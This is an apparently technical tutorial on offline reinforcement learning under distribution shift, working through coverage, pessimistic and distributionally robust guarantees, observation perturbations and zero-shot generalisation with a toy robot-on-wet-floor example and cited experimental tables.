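When the data don't cover the optimal policy, we can normally use a weaker comparator, the best policy that the data do cover. If episodes can start in X, the data cover no policy at all. Every policy must take an action at step 1, so its occupancies of (X, go) and (X, stop) at that step add up to ε, while the data distribution assigns both pairs zero probability. Because a policy doesn't affect where the episode starts, we can't avoid X by choosing a different comparator, as we can with an uncovered state later in the episode.

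Besides tasks that outlast the recordings, Miyaguchi gives another typical reason why the data may cover none of the policies being considered. The behaviour policy may have avoided some actions for undocumented reasons, while the learned policy has a form, such as a Gaussian distribution, that gives every action some probability. Changing that form could then allow some policies that the data covers. If episodes start in a state outside the data, only new data or a new assumption could solve the problem.

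PEVI's theorem holds "for any" initial state, including X, but the bound it gives at X is useless. The optimal policy stops on X and then stays in the safe end state, which the data don't cover either, so all ten penalties are 10 and the bound is 200. Jin and colleagues also prove that the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes for every initial state at once, but this result requires the data to cover the optimal path from every initial state. In a tabular problem, this means that at least a fixed fraction c of all recorded episodes must start in each state and take the optimal action there. The condition fails if the data don't cover one of the starting states. Even when every state appears, the fractions can't add up to more than one, so c is at most 1 divided by the number of states, and the guarantee weakens as c gets smaller.

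If a fraction ε of episodes start where PEVI's bound is 200 and the rest start where it is 0.63, the average bound is 0.63(1 − ε) + 200ε, which exceeds 10 once ε passes about 4.7%. Since no episode can lose more than 10, we can replace the 200 with 10, which lowers the average bound at ε = 5% from 10.6 to 1.1. The constant term in Yin and Wang's bound would also contribute 10ε.

| Share of starts on X | Raw bound | Bound with loss on X capped at 10 | True loss if the robot goes on X | True loss if it stops |
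|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5% | 10.6 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 40.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 200 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The true loss is 5ε or 0, depending on how the software breaks the tie on X. No proof could lower the bound to 0 for every possible floor, because any method must lose at least 2.5 from X, and so at least 2.5ε overall, on either the original floor or the mirror floor.

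The capped bound is informative when ε is small, and an engineer who knew that only one start in a hundred would be on wet floor could reasonably quote it. But it only limits the average loss over all starts. If a company switched on 1,000 robots and 50 of them started on wet floor, all 50 could break while the average loss was 0.25, well below the bound of 1.1.

### Experiments that change the starting point

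In experiments, the learned policy is usually a neural network, and no one can compute C* or a meaningful bound for it. Researchers can instead train a policy as usual, start its test episodes in different states and compare the scores. *RAD* (2026) does this for a method of the same name, which looks up similar states in the best recorded episodes, picks a promising state further along one of them, and uses a generative model to plan a route there. The policies learned from recordings of an agent practising until it reached medium skill, and each test episode began in a state from a separate dataset of random behaviour.

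The table lists scores from the usual starting states, then from the new ones, on the same random-to-expert scale as Liu and colleagues' tests. MOPO penalises uncertainty in a learned model of the environment, and this version of RAD is built on the planner DiffuserLite.

| Task | Conservative Q-learning | MOPO | DiffuserLite | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 45.5 → 37.9 | 53.1 → 62.3 | 41.6 → 37.6 | 44.4 → 39.2 |
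| Hopping | 95.0 → 63.6 | 67.5 → 39.5 | 96.6 → 60.4 | 100.4 → 90.2 |
| Walking | 77.2 → 50.6 | 39.0 → 78.6 | 90.2 → 73.9 | 93.5 → 85.8 |

Conservative Q-learning's score fell by about a third on both hopping and walking. RAD's fell by about a tenth. MOPO's score on walking doubled, which the different starts alone don't easily explain, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable. The starts are also probably not far outside the data, because the training recordings include the agent's earliest practice, when it must have moved almost at random. This test therefore resembles the charging bay more than the wet floor.

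A harsher test in the same paper comes closer to starting episodes in states the data doesn't cover. A simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The experimenters deleted every training episode that entered the bottom-right region of the maze, then started the test episodes there. In the medium-sized maze, RAD reached the goal in 36.7% of episodes, compared with 86.7% when it had the full data and the usual starts. The four other methods scored zero. In the large maze, all five scored zero. With a fifth of the deleted data restored, RAD scored 52.2% in the medium maze and 47.8% in the large one, while the others remained at zero.

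Two of those zeros are uninformative, because MOPO and another of the methods had also scored zero from the usual starts. DiffuserLite's fall is informative, since it had scored 78% and 72% from those starts. The test changes more than the starts, because deleting whole episodes also removes their data on the rest of the maze. RAD's success in the medium maze depends on which recorded states it treats as similar to the current one. In mazes, it measures similarity by distance on the floor plan, which works only if the robot can walk from its new position to the recorded one. Adding a crude lookup of nearby recorded states to DiffuserLite raised its score in the medium maze from 0 to 13.3%, so some of RAD's gain comes from the distance measure and the rest from better targets and planning.

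When episodes start in new states, the method that loses least doesn't always score highest. In another of the paper's tests, on a simpler two-dimensional maze, RAD fell from 78.3 to 38.0 when episodes began in positions from an open arena, while DiffuserLite fell from 32.2 to 28.3.

These scores are returns, whereas the theorems limit suboptimality, and a new start can lower the return even if the policy is optimal. The best possible robot earns 10 from dry floor and 5 from wet floor, so moving its start from dry to wet would halve its score while its suboptimality stayed at zero. None of these experiments measures what an optimal policy would earn from the new starts, so we can't tell how much of each drop is suboptimality.

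*RoboRecover* (2026) tested six general-purpose robot policies on simulated manipulation tasks. From the predefined starts, all six succeeded at least 85.17% of the time. The experimenters then kept the task, instruction and success criterion the same, but first replayed a sequence of actions so that the policy took over after the robot had strayed from a normal attempt. All six did worse, and the best succeeded 64.40% of the time. Some of those positions may be hard even for an expert to recover from. The policies were also not trained with the pessimistic algorithms the theorems describe, so the result is evidence about how policies trained on recorded behaviour respond to new starts, but does not test the theory.

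*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) moved the objects instead of the robot. After a 5 cm shift, a policy adapted from one demonstration averaged 10.4% success over three tasks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 63.6%, and a policy that imitated all 50 demonstrations reached 79.3%. Coverage wasn't the only factor at this distance, since the reinforcement-learning policy beat the 50-demonstration policy on one task, by 88.7% to 59.3%. At larger shifts the 50-demonstration policy had a clearer lead, which the paper attributes to the wider range of states in its data.

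## When the dynamics change

A new starting state puts the robot somewhere unfamiliar, but the world still works as it did in the recordings. Suppose instead that the robot starts on dry floor as before, but the floor has become slightly slippery since the recordings ended. "Go" on F still gives a reward of 1, but now moves the robot onto X with probability 0.05. A ten-step episode has nine transitions between steps, so about 37% of episodes (1 − 0.95⁹) reach the wet floor.

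The data no longer come from the decision process in which the robot will act. This violates Jin and colleagues' compliance condition, so PEVI's theorem no longer applies. The robot's record contains ten million uses of "go" on dry floor, all of which ended on dry floor. They are excellent evidence of how the floor behaved before it changed.

On the slippery floor, the best policy still goes on F and stops on X, and it earns 9.01 on average. A robot that goes on both earns 8.03, so its suboptimality is 0.99, above the theorem's bound of 0.63 for a dry start. More episodes from the old floor would lower the bound, but the loss on the new floor would stay at 0.99. The penalty of 0.032 for "go" on F allows for sampling error in an estimate of the old dynamics, so a change after the sampling doesn't affect it.

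### How the horizon multiplies a small change

If we know how much the dynamics have changed, we can bound how much a policy's value has changed. The usual measure of the change in dynamics is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For "go" on F, the old dynamics give F a probability of 1, while the new ones give F 0.95 and X 0.05. The distance is half of 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.05.

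Suppose the distance is at most δ for every state-action pair that a policy visits under the old dynamics, P. We can replace P with the new dynamics, P′, one step at a time and add up the changes in value. At step h, the replacement moves a probability of at most δ from some next states to others. The remaining H − h steps pay at most 1 each, so the values of two next states can't differ by more than H − h, and the replacement changes the expected return by at most δ(H − h). Summing over the steps gives the standard bound, in which V(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P:

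|V(π, P) − V(π, P′)| ≤ δ · H(H − 1)/2

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.25 for ten steps and 9.5 for 20. It grows almost with the square of the horizon because a longer episode gives the robot more chances to slip and more reward to lose after each slip. With 41 steps, the bound is 41, the largest possible return, so it is vacuous. For episodes that never end, the same argument gives a bound of δγ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is 4.5 out of a possible 10.

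A more careful count improves the bound slightly. At each step, the robot's action has the same result on both floors with probability 0.95, so the robot reaches step h without slipping with probability 0.95 to the power h − 1. If we assume the robot earns nothing after its first slip, its expected return is the sum of these probabilities, 8.03, and its loss is 1.97. The robot that goes on both floors loses exactly this much, so no general bound could be lower.

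A bound on suboptimality has to use this result twice, because the change may have hurt the learned policy and helped its best competitor. Adding 1.97 twice to PEVI's 0.63 gives about 4.6. The true suboptimality is 0.99 if the robot goes on X and 0 if it stops. The calculation uses only how "go" and "stop" have changed on dry floor, since a robot that starts there never leaves it under the old dynamics. It counts the largest possible loss after any slip, so the bound is the same for both robots and would be the same on the mirror floor.

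### Planning for a set of possible floors

Engineers who expect the floor to change can allow for this during training. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning replaces the single estimated dynamics with a robust set of all dynamics within a chosen distance of the estimate. It then looks for the policy with the highest robust value, which is the policy's lowest expected return over the set. In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi combine this with pessimism. Their data come from a single environment, whose dynamics they call nominal, and they judge the learned policy by its robust value over a set around those dynamics.

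Shi and Chi define the set separately for each state-action pair at each step, so the worst case for "go" on F doesn't restrict the worst case for "stop". Without some structure of this kind, finding the best robust policy can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for it, as Panaganti, Xu and colleagues note in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023). With it, the usual backwards calculation needs only one change. In place of the average value of the next state, the robust update uses the lowest such average over the set:

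Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min over P′ in the set of Σ P′(s′) V(s′)

Shi and Chi then subtract a penalty for estimation error and replace any negative result with 0. The penalty shrinks toward 0 as data accumulate, but the effect of the minimum doesn't, because it accounts for possible changes in the dynamics.

The requirement on the data changes too. Ordinary C* compares the data distribution with the comparator's occupancy under one set of dynamics. Shi and Chi's robust concentrability coefficient uses the optimal robust policy as the comparator and is the largest ratio of its occupancy to the data distribution under any model in the robust set. They also cap the occupancy in this ratio at 1 divided by the number of states, which lowers the coefficient but doesn't make an infinite one finite. The coefficient is infinite if even one model in the set leads the comparator to a state-action pair missing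 from the data, even if every other model keeps it on pairs the data cover.

The algorithm does not choose sensibly on X, even though it is given the reward function, which gives 0.5 for stopping there and 0 for going. Its penalty for a pair without data is H, which is 10 here, so both scores fall to 0 or below. The algorithm then replaces negative scores with 0, and the two actions tie, as they did under ordinary pessimism.

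### Which changes a distance allows

Shi and Chi measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of P′(s′) · ln[P′(s′)/P(s′)] over the possible next states. For the slip, P′ gives X a probability of 0.05 and P gives it 0, so the divergence is infinite and a set with any finite radius excludes the slip. On the old floor, "go" leads to F with certainty, and every other distribution puts some probability on a state that P rules out. The robust set for "go" on F therefore contains only the old dynamics, whatever finite radius the engineers choose. Robust concentrability stays finite, and the robust value of the robot's policy is still 10, its value under the old dynamics.

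A Kullback-Leibler set is useful when the old dynamics already allow the event. If the recorded floor slipped once in a thousand steps, a set of radius 0.15 would include a floor that slips once in twenty steps. If the recorded floor had slipped once in a million steps, the radius would have to be about 0.5 to include that same floor.

However, a guarantee that covers rare slips needs more data. In Shi and Chi's theorem, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the smallest positive transition probability that the comparator encounters under the old dynamics. All else being equal, a floor that slips once in a million steps needs a thousand times as much data as one that slips once in a thousand. If the floor never slips, the smallest positive probability on the robot's path is 1. The extra data is then unnecessary because the robust set no longer contains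 any slips, so the guarantee doesn't protect against them.

A total variation set of radius 0.05 does include the slip, at least under the plain definition of the distance. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier theoretical work used a definition that limited the new dynamics to outcomes already possible under the old ones. Such a set excludes the slip, as a Kullback-Leibler set does. They prove that the same worst-case formula holds without that restriction, so the earlier results carry over to the larger set.

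Pessimism reduced the coverage requirement from all policies to the comparator alone, but the larger set requires that coverage in more states. A radius of 0.05 lets 5% of the probability move to any state, so for every state, some model in the set sends the comparator there. Robust concentrability is therefore finite only if the data cover the comparator's action in every state at every step after the first.

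In *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Shi and Chi (2024) assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Their robust set lets the distribution attached to each feature shift by up to a chosen total variation distance. Their main theorem has no coverage condition, so its bound still applies when coverage is poor. The bound adds up the uncertainty about each feature at each step, weighted by how much the comparator uses that feature under whichever model in the set makes this largest.

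If every state-action pair is its own feature, this becomes the tabular problem, with d = 8 for the robot. With a radius of 0.05, the comparator's probability of being on wet floor can be 0.05 at each of nine steps. Even if we set the constants and logarithms in the bound to 1, the wet floor alone contributes √8 × 10 × 9 × 0.05, or about 12.7, which is more than any robot could lose. To get an informative bound, Wang and colleagues assume that the data cover every feature the comparator uses under any model in the set. They then need a number of episodes proportional to d²H⁴/ε², where ε is the target accuracy.

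Some offline methods use robust sets for a different purpose. Panaganti and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same and use the set instead of a penalty to allow for estimation error. The set's radius shrinks as the data include more uses of an action. With a million uses of "go" and a 5% allowance for error, the total variation radius is about 0.003, so the set doesn't include the slip. With only 4,600 uses, the radius would be about 0.05 and the set would include the slip, so the robot with less data would happen to be better prepared for a slippery floor.

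Their Kullback-Leibler version also shows that the centre of the set matters. It adds one imaginary observation of every possible next state to the counts, which gives the wet floor a probability of about one in a million, so a set of radius 0.5 would include the slip. But the radius they use shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of uses, so after a million uses it is far too small to include the slip. In an experiment on a simulated frozen lake, the total variation version of their method learned the optimal policy from about 4,000 samples, while plain value iteration hadn't learned it from 100,000. The lake was equally slippery in the data and in the test, so the dynamics didn't change.

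### States that practice never reaches

An offline dataset might cover X because somebody once drove the robot there. Lu and colleagues study a learner that has no dataset. It practises in the training environment for K episodes, choosing a new policy before each one, and aims for a policy with a high worst-case return over a total variation set around that environment. Although the learner can experiment, it can't reach a state that the training dynamics never lead to, and the worst-case dynamics may still send the policy there. Lu and colleagues call this the "curse of support shift".

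The hard example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step, a bad state that gives 0, and episodes of three steps. Every episode starts in the good state, which in training always leads back to itself. In the bad state, one of two actions leads to the good state with probability p, and the other with a lower probability q. The example has two versions, which differ only in which action is better. The learner never sees the bad state during training in either version, so it cannot learn from training which version it is in.

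With a radius of ρ, the worst case moves the policy to the bad state with probability ρ after the first step. If the policy then takes the wrong action, its robust value falls by ρ(p − q). If ρ is 0.05, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the wrong action lowers the value by 0.04. The learner chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds, so in at least one of them it loses an average of 0.02 or more per episode, or at least 200 over 10,000 episodes. For longer versions of the example, Lu and colleagues prove that the total loss grows in proportion to ρHK. The argument is the same as for the mirror floor, except that the worst case moves the policy to the unfamiliar state instead of the episode beginning there.

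The problem remains when the probability is tiny but not zero. If the good state led to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), every state would be reachable in training, but the learner would need exponentially many episodes to learn anything about the bad state. With H = 30 steps, the probability is about one in a billion per transition. An offline dataset that covers the bad state would solve the problem, as would a simulator that can start from any state.

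*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) finds the same obstacle when several agents learn together. It constructs a game with support shift in which any algorithm's loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

### Why a state worth nothing makes learning possible

In the robust update, the worst case over a total variation set moves probability ρ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state anywhere. The learner can estimate the next states of a familiar action from its data, but it also needs the lowest value over all states, including those it has never seen. In the hard example, that value depends on which action the policy takes in the bad state, and the learner can't know which action is better.

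Lu and colleagues therefore assume "vanishing minimal value", meaning that the lowest robust value over all states is zero. Every policy gets zero in such a state, so the learner can use zero in the update without having visited the state. They prove that the worst case over the set then equals 1 − ρ times the worst case over a smaller set. The smaller set contains only outcomes that the training dynamics allow, each with at most 1/(1 − ρ) times its training probability. The learner can then ignore states outside the support, but it must apply a discount of 1 − ρ at every step.

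The simplest way to satisfy the vanishing minimal value assumption is to have a fail state, which gives no reward and has no exit. Earlier work by Panaganti and others used fail states in offline robust learning to make the computation manageable when there are too many states to list. The assumption is a little more general than requiring a fail state. In one example from Lu and colleagues, a state's only route to any reward has probability ρ. The worst-case dynamics can reduce that probability to zero, so the state has zero value even though it isn't a fail state.

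With this assumption, their algorithm finds a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best, using a number of episodes proportional to min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A larger radius can reduce the number of episodes needed, because the discount makes later steps matter less. For the robot, H is 10 and a radius of 0.05 makes 1/ρ equal to 20, so the radius does not reduce the number of episodes.

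Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the task. Lu and colleagues apply their method to a warehouse that orders stock while demand may shift, and the assumption holds because their model includes an emergency state with no exit. The assumption also suits a machine that can break beyond repair. In other tasks, a designer could add an artificial fail state that the training dynamics never reach. Adding this state changes nothing if the radius is zero. With a positive radius, every transition can lead to the new state in the worst case, which makes the problem learnable but the criterion harsher.

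Other methods rely on similar assumptions. Lu and colleagues report that Liu and Xu's online method, developed independently at about the same time for models with linear features, assumes a fail state. The 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper extends their results to games against an opponent and assumes a zero-value state for every pair of policies the two players might use. This stronger condition is necessary because the opponent can change its policy between episodes, so the analysis has to cover many more value functions than the optimal one.

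### What the robust value leaves open on wet floor

The robot's world already has a fail state, since a broken robot earns 0 for the rest of the episode. Over a total variation set of radius 0.05, the worst case for "go" on F is therefore a 5% chance of breaking immediately. The robust update on dry floor is 1 plus 0.95 times the value of F at the next step, which gives a value of 8.03 over ten steps. The wet floor doesn't appear in this calculation. The table compares three policies.

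| Action on F | Action on X | Return on old floor | Return on slippery floor | Worst case over the set | Robots that break on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | stop | 10 | 9.01 | 8.03 | none |
| go | go | 10 | 8.03 | 8.03 | 37% |
| stop | stop | 5 | 5 | 4.01 | none |

The first two policies both achieve the highest possible robust value from a dry start. A robust algorithm could return either one with zero robust suboptimality, even though on the real slippery floor one earns about 1 less than the other and breaks more than a third of the robots.

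The robust value is still useful to someone who cares about average return. An offline algorithm that gives unseen states a value of 0 and subtracts a penalty of 0.032 for "go" on F would estimate the robot's value at about 7.8. If the penalties are large enough, this estimate is a lower limit on the expected return from a dry start on every floor in the set, whatever the robot does on X. Ordinary pessimism would estimate nearly 10, which is too high for the slippery floor. But the engineers have to choose the radius, because recordings from the old floor don't show how much it will change. If "go" slipped 10% of the time instead of 5%, the robot that goes on both floors would earn only 6.5.

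The engineers could try to use what they know about floors to make the criterion sensitive to the action on X. If they believe that the floor may become slippery but that robots don't break spontaneously on dry floor, they can restrict the set to dynamics that move up to 5% of the probability from F to X. The first policy then has a robust value of 9.01 and the second 8.03, so the robust criterion prefers the robot that stops. But calculating those values requires knowing what "go" and "stop" do on wet floor. With data from dry floor alone, the engineers, like the learner in the hard example, couldn't distinguish a world in which stopping is right from one in which going is right.

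## When observations or contexts change

The robot's observations can change even when the floor does not. Suppose the robot recognises floors with a camera, and somebody installs new lamps after the recordings end. Dry floor now produces a reading, F′, that is not in the dataset. "Go" still earns 1 on dry floor and leaves the robot there, and every episode still starts there.

The theorems treat the policy's input as the state, so a tabular algorithm has a count of zero for F′ at every step. The million uses of "go" on F at each step don't count towards F′. The two actions therefore tie on F′, as they did on wet floor. If the tie goes to "stop", the robot loses 5 on the only kind of floor that the dataset covers well. PEVI's bound for an episode under the new lamps is 200, the same as for a start on X.

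We could instead treat the floor as the state and the lamps' effect as a camera error. The dynamics are then unchanged, so the data come from the right decision process and PEVI's bound is again 0.63. But that bound applies to a robot that takes the action its policy gives for F, and under the new lamps the robot takes the action its policy gives for F′.

A change in observations can also produce a reading that is already in the data. If glare from the lamps made wet floor look exactly like F, the robot would choose "go" on wet floor and break. The penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it depends on how often "go" appears with the reading F, which is a million times per step. Engineers could at least detect a new reading by checking for a count of zero.

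### How much error a perturbation bound covers

If readings of the state can only be slightly wrong, we can bound the damage. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial decision process, in which an imaginary adversary replaces the true state s with a reading from a fixed set B(s). The policy chooses its action from the reading, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses a common choice for B(s), the set of all readings within a distance ε of the true state.

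Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states s and all readings in B(s), between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at the reading. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst adversary lowers the policy's value, from any state, by at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · Δ

where R is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the constant is 182. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is vacuous once Δ exceeds about 0.055. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.005.

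For a deterministic policy, Δ is either 0 or 1, so the bound is either 0 or 182. Suppose instead that wrong readings on dry floor make the robot stop 5% of the time. The true loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25, but the bound is 9.1. For a policy that draws motor commands from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, the bound obtained through the paper's conversion from Kullback-Leibler divergence is informative only if the average command shifts by less than about 0.11 standard deviations.

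Suppose floors come in every degree of dampness, and the readings for fully dry and fully wet floor are a distance D apart. A good policy goes at one end and stops at the other, so its action probabilities must change completely over the distance D. Dividing D into steps of length ε gives about D/ε steps, and the probabilities must change by at least about ε/D in at least one of them. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 5.5% of D. Training cannot remove this limit, because the robot must treat dry and wet floor differently.

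A larger B(s) can also leave no policy that is best from every state. Suppose the adversary can make dry floor look wet and wet floor look dry. If the floor starts dry, the best policy is to go whatever it observes, which earns 10. If the floor starts wet, the best policy is to always stop, which earns 5, while always going earns 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimal policy need not exist in a state-adversarial process. They also construct a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns nothing under attack, while a random policy still earns something.

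Their theorem applies to any policy, including one trained offline, so we can add its bound to an offline guarantee. But offline training does little to keep Δ small, because B(s) may include readings that the dataset lacks, and the policy's action there is arbitrary. If F′ is in B(F) and the tie at F′ is broken in favor of "stop", Δ is 1. If F′ is outside B(F), the theorem doesn't limit the loss.

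### Smoothing the policy around the data

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) show in *RORL* how abruptly a conservative policy's actions can change. They trained a policy with conservative Q-learning on a simulated walking task, then gave it the observation within a distance ε of the true one that changed its actions most. Performance fell sharply even for small ε, and the Q-values jumped between neighbouring observations.

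Their method, RORL, makes Q-values and action probabilities similar across all readings within ε of a recorded state. Smoothing alone could spread a high value from recorded states to dangerous ones just outside the data, so RORL also lowers the Q-values of these nearby readings wherever ten separately trained Q-networks disagree. On running, walking and hopping tasks, it withstood deliberately chosen errors in the readings better than two other methods that use several Q-networks. The errors ranged up to 0.3 on normalised readings, over four times the largest ε used in training. When Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time on the walking task, removing the penalty on nearby readings reduced performance most.

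RORL's theorem assumes linear features and bounds the suboptimality of a policy that receives correct readings. Its bound is tighter than that of an earlier method, PBRL, because the calculation treats the smoothing terms as extra data, although nobody has observed what happens at the readings those terms cover. The theorem does not bound the loss under wrong readings, and RORL's evidence on that loss is experimental.

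### A sensor with a constant bias

Smoothing assumes that errors are small, but a badly calibrated sensor can be far off for a whole episode. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) test this case in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, using agents trained on correct positions in a maze. In each test episode, the reported position was off by an unknown constant, taken from real-world time series, while the maze and its dynamics stayed the same.

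The table gives average scores in the large maze, on the random-to-expert scale. TD3+BC and Diffusion Q-learning are offline methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. "Forecast only" subtracts a bias predicted from the biases in past episodes, and FORL is the paper's own correction.

| Policy | No correction | Forecast only | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Q-learning | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
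| TD3+BC | 3.0 | 8.9 | 34.4 |
| RORL | 2.8 | 21.6 | 71.9 |

Without correction, RORL did no better than the methods without smoothing. A biased position can match a real position elsewhere in the maze, well beyond the radius that RORL smooths over and perhaps well covered by the data. In that case the agent confidently takes an action that suits the biased position rather than its true one.

Each row uses the same trained policy throughout, so the whole gain comes from the corrected input. FORL relies on the fact that subtracting one reading from the next cancels a constant bias. If an agent moves three steps north and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall, whatever its sensor reported. A generative model trained on the original recordings generates a set of possible positions from the recent movements and actions, and the forecast helps choose among them.

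This works because the bias is simply added and the recordings show how agents move around the maze. A single reading is not enough, since infinitely many combinations of position and bias would produce it. The robot under the new lamps has the same problem, because a single observation of F′ could mean either a dry floor under new lamps or a wet floor. It also has fewer ways to solve the problem, since it may break trying to find out.

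### Guarantees for new contexts from the same distribution

Engineers who cannot limit or correct a change may still be able to sample it by recording data in many buildings with different lamps, cameras and floors. In a contextual decision process, each episode takes place in a context, here a building, which fixes the dynamics and rewards until the episode ends. If the state is whatever the camera records, a new background is also a context. Zero-shot generalisation means acting well in new contexts without practising in them.

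Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds for this setting. An experimenter draws n training contexts independently from a distribution and keeps a separate dataset for each. The learned policy then acts in new contexts from the same distribution, observing the state but not the context. Wang and colleagues compare it with the single policy that has the highest average return over the distribution, not with the best policy for each context, because earlier work showed that for some families of contexts the best policy for a new context can't be found without interacting with that context.

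Their first algorithm, pessimistic empirical risk minimisation (PERM), estimates each candidate policy's value in every training context, subtracting penalties as PEVI does, and picks the policy with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, its suboptimality is at most

7 · √(2 ln(6𝒩/δ)/n) + (2/n) · Σ over contexts i and steps h of E_i[Γ_i,h]

Here 𝒩 measures the size of the policy class, roughly the number of policies needed to approximate all the others. E_i[Γ_i,h] is the expected penalty at step h when the comparator acts in context i, calculated from that context's data alone. The part before the sum, the context term, shrinks as the number of contexts grows and doesn't depend on how much data each context has. The rest, the coverage term, is PEVI's bound averaged over the training contexts. It shrinks with more data per context but not with more contexts.

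The context term is large for realistic numbers. Suppose we scale returns so that the maximum is 1, choose among 1,000 policies and set δ to 5%. With 200 contexts, the term is 2.4, so the bound is vacuous. It falls below 1 at about 1,150 contexts and falls to 0.1 at about 115,000.

A second algorithm, pessimistic proximal policy optimisation (PPPO), updates a policy from one context to the next and returns one of the resulting policies at random. Its guarantee holds with probability at least two-thirds and includes a context term of 10H√(ln A/n), where A is the number of actions. For the ten-step robot with two actions and 200 contexts, this term is 5.9 out of a possible 10. With 15 actions, as in the video games described below, and still 200 contexts, it is 1.16H, which is more than the largest possible loss, H. The term falls below H only when there are at least 271 contexts.

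The theorem can cover contexts missing from the training set because the training contexts are sampled at random. If 1% of buildings have an unusual feature, a random sample of 200 will include none of them about 13% of the time. But those buildings are also rare at test time, so failing in all of them lowers the average return by at most 1% of the largest possible return. This applies the reasoning behind missing mass to contexts instead of states.

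The reasoning fails if the test contexts come from a different distribution. Suppose every episode starts on wet floor. 99% of buildings have the real floor, and 1% have the mirror floor, where going is safe and stopping breaks the robot. The best single policy stops and earns 4.95 on average, so a robot that has learned to stop has zero suboptimality on this mix of buildings. If the company then supplies only buildings with mirror floors, the robot breaks in every one, while a policy that goes would earn 5.

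The share of mirror floors has risen by a factor of 100, so κ is 100, and the old bound is zero. Multiplying the two, as for new starting states, would wrongly predict no loss. That calculation is valid only if the comparator is optimal in every case, but here the comparator is only best on average and may be the worst possible policy in a particular context.

### Measured generalisation gaps

Researchers often measure generalisation to new contexts with Procgen, 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on new ones. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) recorded a million transitions from expert agents on 200 levels of each game, then tested policies on 100 other levels. They compared conservative Q-learning and two other offline reinforcement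 learning methods with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions.

Cloning scored highest on both training and new levels, though it fell short of PPO, a standard online algorithm. It also did best when half the data came from a weaker agent. When trained on this mixed data from a single level and tested on the same level, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat cloning in most games, so their weakness appeared when they had to learn many levels at once. With mixed data, the average gap between scores on training and new levels was similar for all methods, which suggests that the conservative methods scored lower on new levels mainly because they learned the training levels less well.

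Mediratta and colleagues then varied the number of levels and the amount of data separately. Spreading a fixed total of one million transitions over more levels, up to 100,000, raised scores on new levels substantially. Collecting ten times as much data on the original 200 levels raised them only slightly and left the gap about the same. This fits the context term, which depends on the number of contexts, not on the data per context.

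The coverage term does not explain why the scores improved. A million transitions over 100,000 levels is ten per level, far too few to cover a good path through each one. PERM's and PPPO's bounds would be vacuous, because they calculate penalties from each context's data separately. The scores presumably improved because a neural network can apply what it learns on one level to others that look similar. Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, also attribute much of the poor performance of offline methods to states outside the data, and find that high-coverage data help even when the recorded behaviour is mediocre.

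Wang and colleagues offer one explanation for cloning's advantage. If nobody records which context each transition came from, the pooled data look the same as data from a single average decision process, and an offline algorithm will learn the best policy for that process. Their one-step example has two contexts and three actions. The recorded behaviour almost always uses the upper action in one context and the lower action in the other, and each earns 1 there. The middle action appears only in the context where it earns 0, so it ranks last in the pooled data. But the upper and lower actions do badly in each other's contexts, so each averages 0 across the two contexts, while the middle action averages 0.5.

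They argue that cloning avoids this mistake because it converges to the teacher's policy, which doesn't depend on the context. Their example doesn't support the argument, because its teacher acts differently in the two contexts. A cloned policy would mix the upper and lower actions and also earn about 0. The argument is more plausible for Procgen, where a single agent had learned to play all of a game's training levels from what was on the screen. Pessimism need not be the cause of the weaker results either. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove in *Generalization in offline RL* that even extreme pessimism can generalise perfectly if it respects the symmetries of the task.

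The scores need a reference point. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents online on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared their returns on 100 new levels with those of a random policy. He evaluated each trained network both by sampling actions from its probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The last column of the table gives the cloning scores from *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), which trains agents inside a learned model of the games and reports beating leading offline reinforcement learning methods on new levels.

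| Game | Random play | PPO, sampled | PPO, most probable action | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 5.31 |
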